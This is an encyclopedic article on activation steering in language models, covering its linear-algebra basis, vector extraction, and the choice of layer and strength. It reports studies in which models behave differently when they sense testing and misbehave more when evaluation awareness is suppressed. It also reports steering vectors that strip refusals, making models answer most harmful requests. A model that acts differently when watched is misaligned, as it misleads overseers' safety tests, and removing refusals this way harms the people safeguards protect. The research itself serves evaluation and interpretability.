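# Activation steering in large language models: fine-grained methods, side effects, and comparison with pruning and fine-tuning

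## What activation steering is and the ideas it rests on

Activation steering changes how a large language model behaves by altering its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while generating text. The person running the model adds a vector to the activations at a chosen point, and the model continues from the altered values. The trained weights do not change, so ceasing to add the vector restores the original model. Researchers have used the method to make models more truthful, more cheerful or less abusive, to change how readily they refuse requests, and to test which internal states cause a given behaviour. Closely related work is called activation engineering or representation engineering.

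### How a transformer turns tokens into activations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A table inside the model holds a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers, for each token. These vectors all have the same length in a given model, such as 1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL, which OpenAI released in 2019. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) tested one of the first steering methods on GPT-2-XL in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*.

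The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two blocks. The attention block contains attention heads that run in parallel. Each head brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, in proportions it computes afresh for every text. For example, in "Maria dropped the vase and it broke", a head can carry information about the vase to the position of "it". The feed-forward block works on each token's vector separately. In its basic form, it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

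Each of the two blocks adds its output to the vector it receives rather than replacing it, and the running total for each token is called the residual stream. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) notes that because the updates are additions, what the early layers contribute carries through to the later layers, which modify it gradually. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It turns the logits into probabilities, picks the next token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

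The model's weights are the entries of the table and of all the matrices, about 1.5 billion of them in GPT-2-XL. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they are the same for every prompt. An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer, and it depends on the text.

### The basic operation

Steering acts on the activations. In its simplest form it is a single addition:

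h′ = h + λv

Here h is the activation of one token at one layer, usually taken from the residual stream. The steering vector v has the same length as h and points in a direction associated with the behaviour. The steering strength is λ. Zero leaves the model unchanged, a positive value pushes it towards the behaviour, and a negative value pushes it away. The result, h′, replaces h in the rest of the computation. If a model had only two numbers per token, with h = (3, 1), v = (0, 1) and λ = 2, the next layer would receive (3, 3).

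A little algebra shows what the addition does at the point where it happens. The usual measure of how far an activation lies along a direction is the projection, the dot product of the two vectors. If v has length 1, the projection of the steered activation onto v is

h′·v = h·v + λ

so it grows by exactly λ. For some other direction u, which might stand for a different property of the text, the projection becomes

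h′·u = h·u + λ(v·u)

and it stays put only if v·u is zero, that is, if the two directions are at right angles. Where they are not, pushing along v also moves the activation along u. This is the simplest way in which steering can have a side effect, a change other than the one that it is meant to produce.

After that point, the effect is no longer simple addition, because the altered vector passes through further non-linear blocks and attention heads carry the change to later tokens. Doubling λ may therefore not double the change in behaviour, and a large enough λ can ruin the generated text.

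Other methods intervene elsewhere. Prompting changes the text the model receives, fine-tuning changes the weights through further training, and pruning sets chosen weights, neurons or attention heads to zero. Engineers usually prune to save computation, but they can also do it to remove a behaviour. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) uses the analogy of a ball on a landscape, in which fine-tuning reshapes the ground, prompting changes the starting point and steering deflects the path. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that intervenes at the very end, on the logits. It notes that activation steering, by comparison, requires access to the model's internals and a choice of layer that depends on the architecture, and carries some risk to fluency and reasoning.

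### The linear representation hypothesis

Adding one fixed vector to a model's activations can change something as specific as how cheerful its prose is. The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts people recognise, such as sentiment, grammatical number or harmfulness, correspond to directions in activation space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a "furriness" direction. An activation far along this direction represents the input as strongly involving fur. Texts about different cats have activations close to one another because they all lie far along this direction and many others.

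*Do You CARE to Generalize?* gives a formal version, in which every activation at a given layer is a weighted sum:

h = b + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ

The vector b is the same for all inputs. The v's are interpretable directions of length 1, nearly at right angles to one another, and each coefficient α is the amount of its direction present in the activation. If activations have this form, steering along v₁ raises α₁ by λ and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. Readings taken along neighbouring directions still shift slightly, because the directions are not exactly at right angles. A concept may also need more than one direction, and a single vector then captures only part of it.

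Much of the evidence concerns reading concepts off activations. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) describes two kinds. The first is that the difference between the vectors for "men" and "women" roughly equals the difference between those for "king" and "queen", so one offset represents gender in both pairs. The second is that a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, recovers a concept such as whether the output will be in French. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, reports that concepts related to trustworthiness become linearly separable early in pretraining, based on probes of partly trained models.

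Reading is weaker than what steering requires. A probe can succeed because a direction is correlated with a concept, even if the later layers make no use of that direction, and then adding the vector would change nothing of interest. Park and colleagues, in a 2024 paper that most of this literature cites, dealt with the two tasks separately. They gave one definition of a linear representation that matches probing and another that matches steering, and they showed that a suitably chosen inner product (a rule for measuring angles between vectors) unifies the two. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates part of their account for attributes that are either present or absent:

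Pr(m = 1 | ℓ + αℓₘ) > Pr(m = 1 | ℓ)

Adding some amount α of the attribute's direction ℓₘ to the context vector ℓ makes the attribute m more probable in the output, which is very nearly the definition of successful steering. However, this applies to the vector from which the model directly computes its output probabilities. Most steering is done in the middle layers, with many non-linear blocks between the change and the output.

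People disagree about how much of the hypothesis is true, partly because they mean different things by it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that it is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) tests a common working version, which assumes that each property has one fixed direction and that the projection onto it rises steadily as the property becomes more present. A direction could fail that test by working at one layer but not another, or by no longer working after further training.

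Steering can still work despite such failures. Ostermann and colleagues say that their argument does not need the hypothesis to hold for all concepts, layers or models. It needs only places in the network where adding a vector has a predictable effect on behaviour, and linearity that is "approximate or local" is enough. Approximate means that the vector may miss part of the concept or include a little of something else. Local means that it may work only at certain layers, on certain kinds of text and within a limited range of λ. This weaker claim is much easier to believe, but it does not guarantee that any particular vector will work, so researchers have to find one that does and test the conditions under which it keeps working.

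### Early history

The idea is older than large language models. Arithmetic on word meanings was already familiar from word embeddings when researchers working on image generators found that moving a model's internal vector in a certain direction put a smile on a generated face. In 2017 Radford and colleagues reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a language model whose value they could fix to make the generated text positive or negative. Dathathri and colleagues (2020) used a separate classifier to push a model's activations towards a chosen attribute. Subramani and colleagues (2022) used gradient descent to find vectors that made a frozen model reproduce given sentences almost perfectly, but each vector required a new search.

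Activation steering took its present form in 2023, when Turner and colleagues introduced Activation Addition, which removed the need for the search. They ran a model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer and subtracted one set from the other. They then scaled the difference and added it to the model's activations while it processed a user's prompt. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of GPT-2-XL's continuations that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%.

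The paper's results on abusive language were more modest. On a standard set of prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations, steering lowered the average toxicity score of OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model from Meta, from 0.134 to 0.112. The continuations also became less fluent, with the disfluency score rising from 8.9 to 13.8, and somewhat less relevant to the prompt. A later revision of the paper adds Meta's newer Llama 3, where toxicity fell only from 0.114 to 0.108 and fluency barely declined. Steering a model toward a topic is evidently much easier than reducing something it already does rarely.

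Li and colleagues developed inference-time intervention independently in the same year. They trained linear probes to find the attention heads whose activations differ between true and false statements, then shifted the output of those heads towards truth. Zou and colleagues then introduced representation engineering, a wider collection of techniques for reading and controlling concepts. One of these techniques uses the main axis along which activations vary across contrasting texts as its direction. Panickssery and colleagues (cited in some later papers as Rimsky and colleagues, 2024) developed contrastive activation addition, which subtracts activations as Activation Addition does but averages the differences over many pairs of examples. An and colleagues describe this averaging as a way to get a more stable direction.

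### Who uses steering now

Academic groups still do much of the work on steering, but at least one large developer also steers its own models, and the best-documented purpose is testing them. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes an experiment on evaluation awareness, a model's internal representation that it is being tested. If a model behaves well partly because of this representation, safety tests overstate how well it will behave in ordinary use. Anthropic computed three vectors for evaluation awareness from contrasting prompts and subtracted them at every layer of Mythos 5, at a strength of 0.01 on a scale where 1.0 is the average size of an activation in the middle layer. It ran 200 audit scenarios and, for comparison, also steered with five control vectors built from sentence pairs unrelated to testing, such as "The train arrived at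 the station" and "The train left the station".

Anthropic derived one of the three vectors from descriptions of agents that behave differently when watched. When this vector was suppressed, Mythos 5 mentioned being tested significantly less often and misbehaved more. The other two vectors had smaller and less consistent effects. The drop in mentions is the firmer finding, because no control vector consistently changed how often the model mentioned tests, while some changed misbehaviour by a comparable amount. Anthropic also warns that such vectors can encode more than awareness of tests, so suppressing one may also change how friendly and conversational the model is.

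There is much less evidence of steering in public products. The original June card listed steering vectors, along with prompt modification and a light form of fine-tuning, among the methods for quietly making Fable 5 less useful for building rival frontier models, according to a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his weblog. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, Fortune (2026) reported. After an outcry over the safeguard being hidden, the company apologised and changed the system. Flagged requests then went visibly to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Willison's follow-up post.

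Steering has not become a fixed part of Anthropic's published tests. The section on model internals in its September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the use of a tool that translates activations into plain language, but reports no steering experiment. A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the November card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how evaluation awareness changes behaviour, which is the kind of question the June experiment addressed. Microsoft Research's *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* steered several open-source reasoning models towards and away from test awareness and found a significant effect on safety behaviour that differed from model to model.

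### Three senses of "fine-grained"

The crudest way to steer is to add the same vector at the same layer to every token of every conversation. Researchers call more selective methods fine-grained, but they can mean quite different kinds of selectivity.

One kind of fine-grained steering selects which parts of the network to change. Inference-time intervention, for example, alters a chosen set of attention heads and leaves the rest of the layer alone. Another kind selects which inputs or tokens to steer. Turner and colleagues add their vector only at some token positions, whereas inference-time intervention adds the same vector at every position. A method can also use a gate, a function that determines from the activations whether to steer or how strongly, so that ordinary requests are unaffected. The remaining kind varies the vector itself, which a method may construct anew for each query.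 Subramani and colleagues' sentence-specific vectors were an early example that required a lot of computation.

A method can combine these kinds of selectivity or have only one of them. Anthropic's experiment on Mythos 5 was coarse in where it acted, changing every layer, and it used fixed vectors. That may be enough to test what a representation does. Unnecessary steering does more harm in a safeguard that runs on millions of ordinary conversations.

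## Building a steering vector and setting its strength

Researchers build most steering vectors in the same way. They write contrastive pairs, which are matched texts with and without the behaviour, run the model on them and record the activations at one layer. They then compute a direction from those activations to use as the steering vector, try it at different layers and strengths, and test their choice on held-out prompts. The arithmetic is simple, so most problems come from the contrastive pairs or the search for a layer and strength.

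### Writing the pairs and recording the activations

The two texts in a pair should differ in the behaviour and little else, because any other consistent difference also ends up in the vector. Contrastive activation addition limits the difference to one token. Both texts contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other ends with the letter of the opposite answer. The researcher records the activation at the answer letter in each text.

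The activation at an answer letter need not resemble the model's state when it writes out the behaviour that the letter stands for. In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took a question about whether to keep a find of buried gold secret and appended "(A)", the greedy answer. When Llama-2-7b-chat continued from there with the wealth-seeking vector added, it recommended honesty.

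Full responses avoid this problem. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) had a language model write 500 responses that showed a concept and 500 that showed its opposite, then averaged the activations over all tokens in each response. They also tried negative examples the model generated from an empty prompt, which removes the need to define an opposite. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) paired each of 20 questions with five prompts that encourage a behaviour and five that discourage it, giving 200 examples per behaviour.

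The token position where activations are recorded also matters. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) built refusal vectors from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and searched over the tokens that follow the user's instruction. The best position was the last token in Gemma 2 2B, the fourth from last in Llama 3.2 3B and the eighth from last in Qwen 3 8B, so a position that works in one model is only a starting point for the search in another.

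### Computing the direction

The usual formula is the difference of means:

v = (1/n₊) Σ h₊ − (1/n₋) Σ h₋

Here h₊ runs over the n₊ activations recorded with the behaviour and h₋ over the n₋ recorded without it. Suppose a model had only two numbers per token, and the averages were (3, 1) with the behaviour and (1, 1) without. Then v = (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0). At a strength of 1.5, the activation (1, 2) becomes

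(1, 2) + 1.5 × (2, 0) = (4, 2)

The second number stays the same because both sets have the same average for it. A strength of 1 would have moved the activation by the gap between the two means, to (3, 2), so a strength of 1.5 moves it past the average activation with the behaviour.

Many researchers normalise v by dividing it by its length. Here the length is 2, so the normalised vector is (1, 0). It points in the same direction, but a strength of 1.5 now gives (2.5, 2), and reaching (4, 2) takes a strength of 3. Strength is measured in units of activation space if the vector is normalised and in multiples of the distance between the means if it is not, so a published strength is hard to interpret without knowing which convention was used.

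A second formula takes the main axis of variation, or first principal component, as in representation engineering. It needs matched pairs. With dᵢ as the difference between the two activations of pair i, the first principal component is the vector w of length 1 that maximises

Σ (w·dᵢ)²

This version leaves the differences uncentred, because subtracting their mean would remove the shift the researcher is looking for. The sign of w is arbitrary, so the researcher has to test which sign increases the behaviour. The method can also find the wrong direction. Two pairs with differences (2, 3) and (2, −3) have a mean difference of (2, 0), but their first principal component is (0, 1), because the second numbers are larger in magnitude than the first, even though they cancel in the mean.

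The third option is a linear probe. A logistic regression learns a weight vector w and an offset b so that

P(behaviour | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

is high for activations with the behaviour and low for the others, and w then serves as the steering vector. A probe looks for the direction that best separates the two sets, which may not be the direction in which they differ. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that both numbers have a variance of 1 within each set and a correlation of 0.5. The best separating direction is then proportional to (2, −1), although the means differ only in the first number. The negative entry helps the probe to cancel shared noise, but in steering it pushes down a number that has nothing to do with the behaviour.

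### Vectors learned by optimisation

Optimisation, unlike these formulas, uses the vector's effect on the model's output to construct the vector. It starts with an arbitrary vector, often zero, measures how it changes the probability of chosen responses, and adjusts it by gradient descent.

Cao and colleagues' method, bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), needs questions that each come with two complete responses, one showing the target behaviour (T) and one the opposite (O). For each batch it draws d, which is +1 or −1 at random, and reduces the loss

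−log σ( dβ [ log p(T | h + dv)/p(T | h) − log p(O | h + dv)/p(O | h) ] )

where σ is the logistic function and β, usually 0.1, controls how far the steered model may depart from the original. Each logarithm compares the probability of a response with and without steering. When d is +1, the loss falls as the vector makes T more likely and O less likely. When d is −1, the method subtracts the vector and rewards the reverse, so that v works in both directions. In Cao and colleagues' test on malicious questions, a BiPO vector raised the share that Llama-2-7b-chat answered from 0% to 73%, while the vector from multiple-choice pairs left it at 0%.

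ReFT-r1, a rank-one form of representation fine-tuning, came out in 2025 with the steering benchmark AxBench. It learns one direction using the ordinary language-modelling loss (the sum of −log p over the tokens of a response that contains the target concept), computed with steering switched on. The direction can also be used to detect the concept, because the projection of an activation onto it estimates how much of the concept is already present.

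Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, argue that BiPO's comparison with the original model holds it back. A reply to a programming question that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge is very improbable to begin with, and a loss that keeps the vector close to the original model's preferences works against it. Their reference-free preference steering (RePS) drops the comparison. For a steered response s and an ordinary response y, it increases

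Δ⁺ = (β⁺/|s|) log p(s | steered) − (1/|y|) log p(y | steered)

Dividing by the lengths |s| and |y| stops long responses from dominating. The factor β⁺ is at least 1 and grows as s becomes less likely than y under the original model, so improbable behaviour gets more weight. A matching term, Δ⁻, trains the vector for suppression. It removes any positive component of the activation along v, instead of subtracting v, and rewards the ordinary response. The loss is −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻). Wu and colleagues also draw the strength at random during training, which made training more stable. Plain vectors trained this way scored higher than BiPO's in all four settings where they tested both.

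The costs of the methods differ mainly in the number of passes through the model.

| Method | Data | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Two sets of texts; pairing is optional | One forward pass per text |
| First principal component | Matched pairs | One forward pass per text, then a small matrix problem |
| Linear probe | Labelled texts | One forward pass per text, then a logistic regression |
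| BiPO | Questions with two opposed full responses | Repeated forward and backward passes |
| ReFT-r1 | Texts with and without the concept (72 of each in AxBench) | Repeated forward and backward passes |
| RePS | Instructions with an ordinary and a steered response (72 pairs per concept) | Repeated forward and backward passes |

Tuning multiplies the compute needed for the last three. Wu and colleagues used 72 trial runs for each combination of objective and method on their smaller models and 168 on the larger ones. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a BiPO search that trained 32 vectors in all, covering nine layers of Llama 3.1 70B and seven layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

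### Choosing the layer

The standard advice is to steer at the middle layers, which the BiPO search found most effective. Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, tried layers 8 to 25 on three models with seven or eight billion parameters each and 15 behavioural tasks. The best results clustered around layer 14 of 32. They suggest that early layers are still processing the question and late layers are already converging on an answer.

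There are exceptions. When Turner and colleagues tried their wedding vector at different layers of GPT-2-XL, it already worked at the first layer, worked best at layer 6 of 48, and became less effective after that. Bringing up a topic may need less processing than changing an attitude. Neighbouring layers can also differ for reasons particular to one model. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, found that vectors at layers 23 and 24 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B did worse than those at nearby layers, and traced the problem to the normalisation step at the start of layer 25.

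Bas and Novak tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and found no relationship between how far apart the positive and negative examples lie and how well the vector steers (r = −0.045). The only reliable way to choose a layer is to generate text while steering at several layers and compare the results.

### How the added vector reaches the output

Steering could work through an attention head's scores, its values, or the feed-forward blocks. The scores set how much the head draws on each earlier token, and the values are what it draws from them. Cheng and colleagues tested these routes separately for refusal. For each new token, they ran the model without steering and stored one kind of activation, then ran it again with steering, using the stored activations in place of the steered ones.

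Freezing all the attention scores in this way weakened steering by only 8.8% on average across the three models. Freezing the values weakened it by 64%, and removing the vector's direct contribution to the feed-forward blocks weakened it by 45%. In Gemma 2 2B, steering against refusal made the model comply with 80% of harmful requests. That rate fell to 74% with frozen scores and to 6% with frozen values.

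Part of the reason is that the researchers added the same vector at every token. A head takes a weighted average over tokens, so identical additions have the same average whatever the weights. Steering therefore adds a fixed vector to each head's output, specific to that head, apart from rescaling by normalisation. Cheng and colleagues converted these fixed vectors into vocabulary scores. For one head in Gemma, words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding" consistently scored highly, even with a trained steering vector that looked meaningless when converted directly.

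About a tenth of the connections between the models' components were enough to reproduce 85% of the steering effect. Vectors from difference of means, language modelling and preference optimisation pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42 (1 would mean the same direction), yet the connections they relied on overlapped by roughly 90% or more. Which connections a vector relies on may therefore depend less on how it was extracted than on the layer where it is added. The study covers one behaviour at one layer per model, so this is only a reasonable guess for other behaviours.

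Sinii and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train vectors, one layer at a time, to improve mathematical reasoning. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector at the second-to-last layer also bypassed the attention scores. It worked through the last feed-forward block and by directly raising the output scores of words such as "calculations". In Llama 3.1 8B, about 70% of the gain remained when the vector skipped the last attention block, and no single attention head accounted for the rest.

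The vector at the last layer worked much more simply. In Qwen, it mostly made the model begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without steering, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama, the vector favoured "Step" as the opening. A trivial change in wording can therefore produce a large improvement, so researchers should check which tokens a trained vector promotes before concluding that it has captured something like careful reasoning.

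The same study shows why a steering vector is specific to the layer it was trained for. One layer after a vector was added, the shift it caused was almost uniform across tokens, but the shift drifted in later layers and was nearly orthogonal to the vectors trained for them. By the final layer, shifts that began at different layers had become similar, except for the one made at the final layer itself. Vectors at different layers can therefore produce much the same output by different means.

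### Finding the usable range of strengths

Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out what strength does in a simplified model, in which one matrix turns the activation directly into the scores for the next token. For each token z, let M(z) be its average log-probability in contexts with the concept minus its average in contexts without it. Adding λ times the difference of means then changes the token's probability to

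p_λ(z) ∝ p(z) × exp(λM(z))

As λ increases, a token gains probability as long as its M is above the current average, which also rises with λ. Most tokens related to the concept therefore become more likely at first, then less likely as probability concentrates on the few tokens with the highest M.

For example, suppose that "happy" has a probability of 9% and M = 1, "ecstatic" has 1% and M = 2, and all other words share 90% with M = 0. At λ = 2, "happy" rises to about 32% and "ecstatic" to 26%, which leaves over 40% for other words. At λ = 6, "ecstatic" rises to 98% and "happy" falls to 2%, so the text is joyful but useless because almost no probability is left for other words.

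The cost for ordinary text follows from the same model. Cross-entropy, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, rises for small strengths by about

½ × Var(M) × λ²

where Var(M) is the variance of M over the next token, averaged over contexts. There is no term in λ alone, because a perfectly trained model already sits at the lowest point. Doubling a small strength thus quadruples the damage, while the gain in the concept grows roughly in proportion at first. This favours moderate strengths.

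Real transformers normalise the residual stream before computing the output, which fixes its overall size. As λ grows, λv makes up more of the normalised stream, and in the limit the output depends only on v, whatever the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the predicted patterns in eleven models, with some exceptions. At high strengths, punctuation sometimes became the most likely token, and the measured presence of the concept fell.

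Such breakdowns may explain why Bas and Novak saw a different curve. Their trait expression scores peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell, while coherence declined throughout and approached zero at the highest strengths. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the same kind of damage in Qwen3.6-27B. Uniform steering at layer 32 raised cross-entropy more at higher strengths, consistent with a drop in judged coherence.

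Taimeskhanov and colleagues draw a two-step rule from this. The first step is to find the upper limit λ* by raising the strength until the model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens or writes the same thing whatever the prompt. The second is to search between 0 and λ* for the strength that brings out the concept most while keeping cross-entropy within a chosen threshold.

Without the budget, a search can choose a strength that greatly reduces accuracy on other tasks. Cui and Chen used whichever strength scored best on the target task, which was as high as 32 for a test of sycophancy (agreeing with the user's views) and 8 for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, fell by an average of 21 points when steering for the sycophancy test and 13 when steering for TruthfulQA. With strengths limited to 5,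 the average drop for the two tasks was 9 points. They recommend starting at about 1 with an unnormalised vector, which matches the gap between the means in the example above.

The final check needs new prompts, since the best of many settings will look good on the prompts used to select it. Wu and colleagues use ten new instructions for each concept, choosing the strength on five and reporting the score on the other five. A judge model rates each response from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept, whether it is relevant to the instruction, and how fluent it is. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings and is zero if any of them is zero, so fluent text about the concept scores zero if it is irrelevant to the instruction.

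### Why strengths do not carry over

A steering vector's effect depends on its size relative to the activation it is added to. Activations usually grow longer with depth, since every block adds to the residual stream. A normalised vector at a strength of 5 is half as long as an activation of length 10, but only a twentieth as long as one of length 100. Activation length also varies between models, as does how strongly later layers respond to a given direction. Using an unnormalised vector helps adjust for differences in activation length, because the gap between the means tends to grow with the activations, but not for differences in how later layers respond.

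The best strength can vary even within one layer of one model. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' analysis, the peak for each token depends on the prompt. Bas and Novak found that vectors built from more examples worked best at higher strengths. They take this as a sign of better vectors, but the raw difference also shrank as they added examples, so part of the increase in strength may only make up for a shorter vector.

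Whole vectors sometimes transfer between closely related models. A trained vector's length sets its strength, so transferring it tests direction and strength together. Sinii and colleagues moved sets of trained vectors, one per layer, between versions of the same model. Vectors from the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. At the 7B size, the figure was 55%, and vectors from the mathematics version made the instruction-tuned model perform worse than it did with no vectors.

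### Better examples

Averaging gives every example equal weight, although some texts express a concept far more clearly than others. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) instead weights examples using influence functions, which estimate how much more the model would prefer completions with the concept if a given example counted for more in training. The estimate is lower for examples that would also disturb many of the model's other predictions. Each layer has its own weights, and a temperature setting controls how strongly they favour the highest-scoring examples.

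Dixon and colleagues apply the weights in activation transport rather than in a simple added vector. Activation transport rescales and shifts each entry of the activation so that its distribution on ordinary text resembles its distribution on text with the concept. In a version that fits all layers jointly, weighting cut the share of toxic continuations from 9.5% to 1.8% in Gemma-2-2B and from 10.1% to 5.2% in Llama-3.2-3B, with no loss of MMLU accuracy compared with the unweighted version.

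In the version that fits each layer separately, weighting lowered toxicity in Llama from 25.7% to 17.7%, but MMLU accuracy fell from 52% to 28%. Weighting also cut the success rate for making Llama mention a given object from 25% to 3%. All of these comparisons use the same nominal strength, so some of the gains may arise because the weighted maps change the activations more. The method also needs a gradient for every example and an approximation of the curvature of the model's loss, so it takes much more computation than averaging. It is not yet known whether the weights would improve an ordinary difference of means.

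Cui and Chen's Painless Activation Steering builds its examples from the questions that the model gets wrong on a labelled multiple-choice dataset. In the most selective variant, each of these questions goes into the positive set with the correct answer and into the negative set with the model's answer. The pipeline then computes the difference between the two sets' mean activations and searches for the layer and strength on separate data. A run on a dataset of 4,000 questions takes about 103 seconds and needs no hand-written prompts. The sample can be small, since accuracy improved only moderately as the training set grew from 12 questions to 2,400.

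The best variant for each group of tasks raised accuracy by about 10 points on social bias, 5 on moral judgement and 35 on the two alignment tests, sycophancy and TruthfulQA. The 35-point figure deserves some caution because, for sycophancy, adding the gains in the paper's tables to the unsteered accuracies gives impossible totals of 103% to 106% on all three models. The TruthfulQA gains, which range from 8 to 33 points depending on the model and variant, do not have this problem.

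Steering hardly improved knowledge and reasoning. On two sets of science questions and the LSAT, the American law school admission test, scores for Llama 3.1 8B and a Mistral-based model either fell slightly or rose by up to 3 points. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained between 3 and 7 points, but it had started well below the other two, at 63% on one of the science sets against 86% for Llama 3.1 8B, so the vector may have helped it use knowledge it already had. Cui and Chen point out that adding a fixed vector is equivalent to changing a single bias term, a constant that the network adds whatever the input. A constant can make a model more cautious or candid, but it is hard to see how it could supply a missing fact or step in an argument.

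## Choosing which parts of the network to steer

A steering vector added to the residual stream can change every entry of the activation, which has 4,096 entries in LLaMA2-7B-Chat, a 2023 Meta model used in much of this research. Some of these changes are unrelated to the target behaviour because the contrastive texts used to derive the vector also differ in other ways. An obvious remedy is to find the parts of the network that matter most for the behaviour and steer only those.

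Steering can target a whole layer or a smaller part of the network, such as an attention head, which outputs 128 numbers in LLaMA2-7B-Chat. Finer targets include the features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from an activation and the neurons of a feed-forward block, which are the numbers the block computes between its two matrices. The finest target is a single entry, or dimension, of an activation vector.

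Steering a small set of units is precise only if those units matter for the target behaviour and for little else. Steering fewer units does not by itself reduce side effects, because the directions for most concepts have non-zero values in many entries. Changing even one entry of the activation vector can therefore shift many concepts at once.

### Attention heads

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, selected heads with linear probes. They ran LLaMA-7B on 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA and trained one probe per head to tell true answers from false ones. On held-out pairs, many probes did no better than chance, while the best one, for the 18th head of layer 14, was right 83.3% of the time. The method keeps the K heads with the most accurate probes and shifts the output z of each:

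z′ = z + ασθ

Here θ is the head's truthful direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and α is the steering strength, measured in standard deviations. Heads outside the top K stay unchanged.

With the method, Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, gave truthful answers 65.1% of the time, up from 32.5%. Li and colleagues also found a tradeoff between truthfulness and helpfulness. A model that always replies "I have no comment" never says anything false, so their main score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness.

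Since a probe can succeed on a head that has little effect on the text, Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Locus*, selected heads by a different measure. Their method, LocUS, starts from a list of words related to the property, such as "terrible" and "wonderful" for sentiment, which it draws from the contrastive texts. Each word has a direction in the residual stream, namely the column of the output matrix that the model uses to compute the word's logit. For each head, LocUS picks 50 of these directions and measures how much of the head's output they can reproduce:

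e = 1 − ‖Y − UC‖² / ‖Y‖²

The columns of Y are the head's outputs on a set of sample texts, U contains the word directions, and C contains the best-fitting weights. LocUS keeps the heads whose e is more than two standard deviations above the average. In each of these heads, it restricts the difference of means to the part that 20 word directions can express, which leaves about 16% of the head's dimensions.

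Tallini and colleagues compared LocUS with a difference of means applied at every layer, using three models of seven or eight billion parameters and three tasks. LocUS had the stronger effect on the target behavior in eight of the nine combinations. The exception was sycophancy in Llama 8B, which no method reduced noticeably. In Mistral-7B, steering 41 of the 1,024 heads with LocUS cut the share of positive continuations to film reviews from 63% to 1%, while the difference of means cut it to 25%. Steering the same number of heads chosen with probes was less effective, and in two of the models it raised toxicity.

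The results were similar in a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, where LocUS steered about 3% of the heads. Toxic responses fell from 28.6% to zero with LocUS and to 2.0% with the whole-layer method. Positive continuations fell from 65% to 1% with LocUS and to 39% with the whole-layer method. The gap was smaller for sycophancy than for positive continuations. The sycophancy score fell from 75.8 out of 100 to 54.4 with LocUS and 58.2 without it.

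Most of the gain came from selecting heads, which on its own beat whole-layer steering in all nine combinations on the smaller models. The effect of also restricting steering to word directions varied. In Mistral-7B, adding this restriction raised MMLU accuracy from 61.2% to 62.1%, about the unsteered level, but also raised toxicity from 0.3% to 2.0%.

LocUS damages fluency more than whole-layer steering does. In the 67-billion-parameter model, perplexity (the exponential of cross-entropy) rose from 5.8 to between 9.1 and 9.4 with LocUS, compared with at most 7.3 with whole-layer steering. One likely reason is that LocUS lengthens the vectors for the remaining heads until their total length matches that of the whole-layer vectors, so it steers each of those heads much more strongly.

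MMLU accuracy barely changed, partly because Tallini and colleagues considered only steering strengths that, on validation data, kept at least 99% of the unsteered MMLU accuracy and at most doubled perplexity. From these, they chose the strength with the largest effect on the target property. LocUS also requires a property that shows up in particular words, as toxicity and sentiment do.

### Sparse-autoencoder features

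A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands:

h ≈ b + Σ aⱼdⱼ

aⱼ is the activity of feature j, and dⱼ is its direction. Most features have zero activity on any given text. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts, so they look like natural units for steering.

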